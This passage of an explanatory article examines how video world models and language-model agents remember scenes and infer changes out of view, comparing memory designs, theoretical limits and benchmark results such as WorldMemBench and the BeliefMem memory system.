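| 4, still no car | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 5, still no car | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The agent grows less certain where the car is for three steps. It grows more certain from the fourth step, because the car has not come out and would have by then if it had never stalled. An agent that turned its camera away would not get this evidence, and after four steps it should assign a probability of 0.41 to the car being in the open.

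A memory that only replays a stored picture of the car entering the first spot leaves the car there forever. Moving the car forward one spot per step would be closer to the truth, but the car would then always come into view at the fourth step, which happens only 41% of the time. A video world model shows one future per run, so it can express the belief only across many runs, with the car coming into view at the fourth step in 41% of them.

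Many current world models generate an invented place for a player to explore, so the parts the player hasn't seen have no true state for the model to get right. The model's belief about them still makes sense as the probability of each continuation in worlds like those in the training data. But the model has to stay consistent with anything the player has already seen.

### Four ways to store the past

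Kim names four forms that memory can take in a world model: recurrent compression, token memories, banks for retrieval and explicit spatial memory.

| Store | What it keeps | What a new frame does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size recurrent state | A learned summary of the whole history | Replaces the summary with a new one | New details crowd out old ones |
| Attention over past tokens | Every frame still in the window | Joins the window, perhaps pushing out the oldest frame | Cost grows with the window, and older frames vanish completely |
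| Bank of stored observations | Selected frames, often with the camera's position | Joins the bank and prompts a search for related frames | The search misses the useful frame or finds an outdated one |
| Spatial map | Surfaces and their positions in three dimensions | Adds to or corrects the map | Things that move or change leave stale copies |

A recurrent state is the only one of the four that the model normally rewrites in full at every step, so the model can update its estimate of the car's position while the car is hidden. Dreamer's world model works this way. Recall to Imagine (Samsami et al., 2024) replaces Dreamer's recurrent network with a linear one that can learn from much longer sequences. It scored above human level in Memory Maze, a game in which an agent must remember where coloured objects are. But the objects don't move, so the game tests memory for places and not inference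 about hidden motion.

A model that uses attention, such as Dreamer 4, keeps past frames rather than an estimate of the hidden state, so it must work out the hidden car's position again each time. RELIC, a model from late 2025, fits in more history by heavily compressing old frames and tagging them with the camera's position.

A bank can hold far more than a window because the model reads only a few entries at a time. WorldMem (2025) stores past frames with their camera positions and times, and *Sekai2* (2026) describes it as recovering scenes across large gaps in time and viewpoint. The model could use the recorded times to work out how long the car has had to move. But a search by camera position finds pictures of the wall, and it will probably miss the best clue if that is a frame from another room in which somebody switches off the car's remote control. *GROME* (2026) points out that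 retrieved frames must also still fit into the model's limited context.

A spatial map can show a wall from angles that no stored frame covers. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025) builds a map from the static parts of a scene, so it includes walls but leaves out moving cars. *Alaya-EVOKE* (2026) also keeps spatial information in an external store, so that the computation needed to generate the next frame stays bounded during a long session.

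*Memory Tax* (2026) compared how well several kinds of memory for world models keep scenes consistent. Retrieving past observations and feeding them back to the model kept scenes strongly consistent. Latent and cached memories, which are more elaborate, did not reliably do better.

### What a fixed design can copy and track

A state of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B histories. Suppose a recurrent network's state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so the network cannot copy every string longer than about 14,000 letters, however it is trained. Jelassi and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind in 2024. They also showed that a two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings, because attention can find the matching place in the original and read off the next symbol.

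A recurrent network can still hold a belief within this limit, since a belief can be as compact as the growl count. Reproducing an earlier view is closer to copying, because the player may turn to face any part of the scene at any time. Two minutes of video at 24 frames per second contain 2,880 frames, so this state would have about 23 bits per frame. Frames of one scene overlap heavily, so the network needs to store much less than a full copy of each, but the amount still grows as the player explores new places.

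Attention has the opposite weakness, which shows in the earlier puzzle of tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. There are only 120 possible orders, so a recurrent network needs little memory, and it can apply one shuffle after another for as long as they continue. A transformer, however, processes the whole series in a fixed number of layers. Merrill and colleagues argued in 2024 that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, neither fixed-depth transformers nor many linear recurrent networks can track such an order through series of unlimited length. In the same year, Lu and colleagues showed that problems of this type can be rewritten as partially observable decision problems (POMDPs).

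The linear networks have since improved. Suppose each press of a button switches a lamp in another room on or off. A network can track the lamp by storing 1 for on and −1 for off, and multiplying by −1 at each press. Many earlier designs allowed only multipliers between 0 and 1, which can shrink the stored number but never flip its sign. Grazzi and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that allowing negative multipliers lets linear networks solve this kind of problem. Tracking five objects also requires exchanging numbers within the network's state, which later designs such as DeltaProduct (2025) can do.

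Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a transformer can track any finite set of states if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of layers. All these results concern what a model could compute with suitable weights, and they don't show that training on video will produce those weights.

### How far back do current systems reach?

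Early interactive models had almost no memory. GameNGen, which imitated the video game *Doom*, lost track of unseen enemies within seconds, according to heise online's article *Genie 3*. In Oasis, a Minecraft imitation from 2024, looking straight up at the sky made the model create a new world, as Willison (2024) noted. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) puts the memory of Google DeepMind's Genie 2 at about 10 seconds.

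Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that Genie 3 stays largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back one minute. They call this consistency emergent because Genie 3 generates the world frame by frame without relying on an explicit three-dimensional model.

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to selected testers in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. The comparison seems to be with Genie 3's one minute of visual memory, but the report gives no figure for how long an object can stay out of view and still return correctly. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can drift over time.

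Other systems can keep track of a scene for about a minute while using much less stored material at a time. *ReWorld* (2026) describes a model that combines a small window of recent frames with a bank of landmarks, searched by camera position. The model could still regenerate the starting view at the end of 64-second journeys that returned to where they began. By then, a plain window had dropped the first frames, and attention over the full history had run out of computer memory. The training data included paths that retrace their steps, which are rare in ordinary videos.

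Returning to a scene several times is a harder test of memory than returning once. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models by turning the camera away and back three times and comparing each return with the opening view. On scales from 0 to 1, the average score for an object's appearance fell by 0.23 between the first return and the third, and the score for a person's identity fell by 0.22. Part of the decline came from the camera, which pointed less accurately each time. But the scores for whole scenes also fell when the researchers counted only cases in which the camera had left and returned properly. These models generate each new stretch of video from their own earlier output, so a small mistake on the first return can become part of the evidence they use to generate the second.

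Comparisons between models can't show which store is best, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran one model, LingBot-World-v2, in three ways: with its full history, with only recent frames, and with recent frames plus older ones that showed the current view.

| Measure | Full history | Recent frames only | Recent frames plus retrieval |
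|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of people on return | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Appearance of objects on return | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Appearance of the scene on return | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Progress of events on return | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Correct final state of events | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Seconds to generate a video | 322 | 260 | 263 |

Retrieval recovered most of what the short window lost and took hardly any extra time. The full history contains every frame that retrieval could supply but scored lower for events, so the model must have used the longer record less well. Dropping old frames hurt the memory of people and objects but barely affected the scores for events, which suggests that the two depend on different abilities.

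### Remembering a view and inferring a change

A test that compares the view after the camera returns with the original view measures whether the scene stayed the same. This works for static objects such as walls, but if the scene contains a moving car, a model scores highest by freezing the car in place.

A model can keep a video consistent from one frame to the next and still lack memory of earlier scenes. In *LongWM-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 interactive models, Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0 both scored about 79 out of 100 for consistency between frames. When the camera returned to an earlier scene, Lyra 2.0 scored 80 and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 25. Sustaining a change already under way was harder for all the models. The best scored 36, and eight scored below 20.

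*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) directly tested how models handle change that happens out of view, using 225 everyday processes such as water filling a glass or a match burning down. Each process started in view. The researchers then asked the model to interrupt the view, for example by putting cardboard in front of the scene or switching off a light, and to restore it afterward. Models with camera controls instead had to turn the camera away and back. The researchers scored only videos in which the process had started and the view had been interrupted.

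| Model | Process advanced while hidden | Scene stayed coherent | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 27.3% | 0% |
| LingBot-World | 3.4% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Gen3C | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0% | 88.2% | 0% |

The two most coherent models never advanced the process. They kept the scene consistent by keeping it still.

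The models could often continue a process while it was in view, so ignorance of physics doesn't explain the failures. In a separate comparison that averaged Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in 84.6% of videos when nothing interrupted the view and in 17.4% when something did. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because many videos with large camera movements come from computer-generated scenes in which nothing else moves. They also examined examples from VMem, a model that retrieves stored views, and found that it recalled the opening frame almost perfectly but did not advance the process.

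*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one test, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed, but it may still be on the floor, have vanished or have split in two. Only 2,073 of the videos showed the target leaving and returning clearly enough to judge. Some of the best-looking models kept the target in view, so those videos could not test what happens when it is hidden, and Hailuo 2.3 produced a usable return in only 6% of its videos.

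Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional map, brought the target back in 73% of its videos. It builds this map from an existing video, so it starts with more information than most models receive. A judging model then rated whether the target had returned in the right state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gen3C scored 0.71 when the event had moved the target and 0.56 when it had changed the target in place, for example by folding it. Lu and colleagues explain that a record of where surfaces were cannot supply a change it never contained. In one family of models, the larger version had about ten times as many parameters as the smaller one but scored lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.66.

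In *WorldMemBench*, HY-WorldPlay led the nine models on every measure of static memory but scored only 0.294 for events, while LingBot-World scored 0.81. HY-WorldPlay's low event score mostly reflects a failure to start events, not a failure to continue them out of view. Zhou and colleagues scored any event that failed to start as zero, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of its events. Dividing 0.294 by 0.317 gives an average of 0.93 for the events that did start. The gap between its static memory and event scores therefore adds little evidence that remembering and inferring are separate skills.

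That figure is hard to reconcile with the result from Ma and colleagues, in which the same model never advanced a hidden process. The events HY-WorldPlay started may have been easy. Some may also have finished before the camera left, so the model could pass a question about the final state without advancing anything out of view. Ma and colleagues excluded such cases, so their test measures hidden change more strictly.

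All three studies use other AI models to judge the videos. These judges agreed with people fairly well, and the ones used by Ma and colleagues agreed with human raters on hidden progress slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a judge can assess whether an object's return looks natural but not whether the object is where its hidden motion would have taken it. *MemoBench* (2026) partly addresses this with 360 reference videos in which objects leave the view and come back. None of the ten models it tested kept track of the objects reliably.

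A reference video shows only one outcome. After four steps, the car may be out in the open or still behind the wall, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether the model gave these outcomes the right odds. Testing the model's belief would require generating many continuations of the same history and counting how often each outcome occurred. The three studies score one video at a time, so passing them all would show that a model can advance a hidden process, but not that it gives the possible outcomes the right probabilities.

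Lin (2026) raises a different objection in *Persistent Computational State*, that some of the failures come from the software that runs the models. This software often deletes a model's internal state after each request, on the assumption that the model can recompute it. Some world models can't, so even a perfect memory would be lost between requests. This could explain sudden resets in a long session, but not why a process stops within a single video when the light goes out.

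### Moving what nobody sees

Several newer systems add a separate process for things out of view. *LiveWorld* (2026) describes one that keeps a fixed three-dimensional background and updates moving objects independently of the camera, so they appear in their new positions when the camera returns. In tests by Lu and colleagues, LiveWorld brought the target back in 40% of videos and scored 0.60 for the target's state. Gen3C, which has no such process, scored 0.64 overall. Updating hidden objects separately did not yet give better results in that test, though it is a sensible design.

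*WorldRuler* (2026) argues that past frames can't always reveal the state of things out of view, so its system stores each object's state explicitly, such as whether a gate is open, and updates it by written rules. If a player pulls a lever that opens a distant gate, a rule immediately changes the gate's stored state, and the gate appears open when the player arrives. This works only for changes covered by a written rule, so a melting ice cube would need its own.

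*World Observer* avoids rules by generating a second video, a panorama that always covers the player's whole surroundings. The panorama still shows events outside the player's view, so the model can treat them as ordinary video. It has to generate a larger picture instead of remembering what the player can't see. This helps with the cat and the bed, but an object behind a wall may be hidden from the panorama too.

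A system that keeps only one version of each hidden object resembles a particle filter with a single particle. It can put the car in a plausible spot, but it can't represent a probability of 0.69 for the fourth spot and 0.26 for the third. Keeping a hundred versions with different random stalls, and removing those in which the car should already have appeared, would approximate the belief in the table above. One version may be enough for a game, since the player will see only one outcome, but a robot about to reach behind the wall needs the probabilities.

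### Hypotheses in words

Agents built on language models often store their memories as written notes. Suppose an agent calls an online service several times and gets no reply. Most memory systems would store a conclusion such as "the service has failed". The agent then avoids the service, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the note. *Belief Memory* calls this a self-reinforcing error and proposes BeliefMem, a system that stores competing explanations, each with its own probability. Here, it could store both the possibility that the service is down for good and the possibility that it is limiting how often the agent can call.

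A language model reads each new observation, extracts the conclusions it supports and rates the strength of the evidence for each from 0 to 1. A new conclusion enters the memory with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If an observation of strength Δ supports a conclusion that the memory already holds with probability p, the new probability is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. This formula, called noisy-OR, treats the observations as separate chances for the conclusion to be true. Two observations of strength 0.7 raise the probability to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, the system resets the old one to 0.25 and keeps the previous value as a dated record. When the agent needs a memory, it sees up to four candidates for each fact together with their probabilities.

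These numbers are not a belief in the strict sense. They need not add up to 1, and *Belief Memory* describes them as confidence scores and not calibrated probabilities. They also depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem used this system and gave every growl a strength of 0.85:

| Growls, in order | BeliefMem: tiger on the left | BeliefMem: tiger on the right | Exact belief: tiger on the left |
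|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, right | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Right, left, left | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The latest contradiction outweighs all earlier evidence. That can be useful for facts that change, such as whether a service is working, but it wastes evidence about facts that stay fixed.

BeliefMem was nevertheless the best on average in both of its main tests. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text, it completed 59.9% of the tasks, compared with 54.0% for ReadAgent, the best of the other memory systems, and 22.4% for an agent with no memory. The lead over ReadAgent was about 16 of 274 tasks, and it depended on how many example episodes the memory contained. BeliefMem did best with 1,500 episodes, but it completed 53.3% of the tasks with 2,000 and 54.7% with 2,500, about the same as ReadAgent. On LoCoMo, which asks questions about long conversations,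 BeliefMem scored 42.4 out of 100 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The best published score for a rival using the same language model was 41.0.

Restricting BeliefMem to one conclusion per fact reduced its success rate in ALFWorld from 59.9% to 28.7%. This drop exaggerates the benefit of keeping alternatives, because ordinary systems that also store single conclusions, such as ReadAgent, did much better than 28.7%. Another version of BeliefMem kept all the candidates but hid their probabilities from the agent. It completed 51.8% of the tasks, about eight points fewer than the full system, which is a fairer measure of what the probabilities add.

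The strongest evidence for the central idea comes from a test of recovery from wrong conclusions. The researchers selected 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked high in memory and the right one was missing from the results. They then supplied a random mix of correct and misleading observations. Afterward, BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions.

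BeliefMem shares one limitation with a stored frame. As a note ages, the system becomes less likely to retrieve it, but the note's probability stays the same. Suppose the agent is 91% sure that a service is down, and a service that is down has a 10% chance of being repaired each hour. If repaired services keep working, a filter would lower the probability to 32% after ten hours without news, while BeliefMem would still show the agent 91%.
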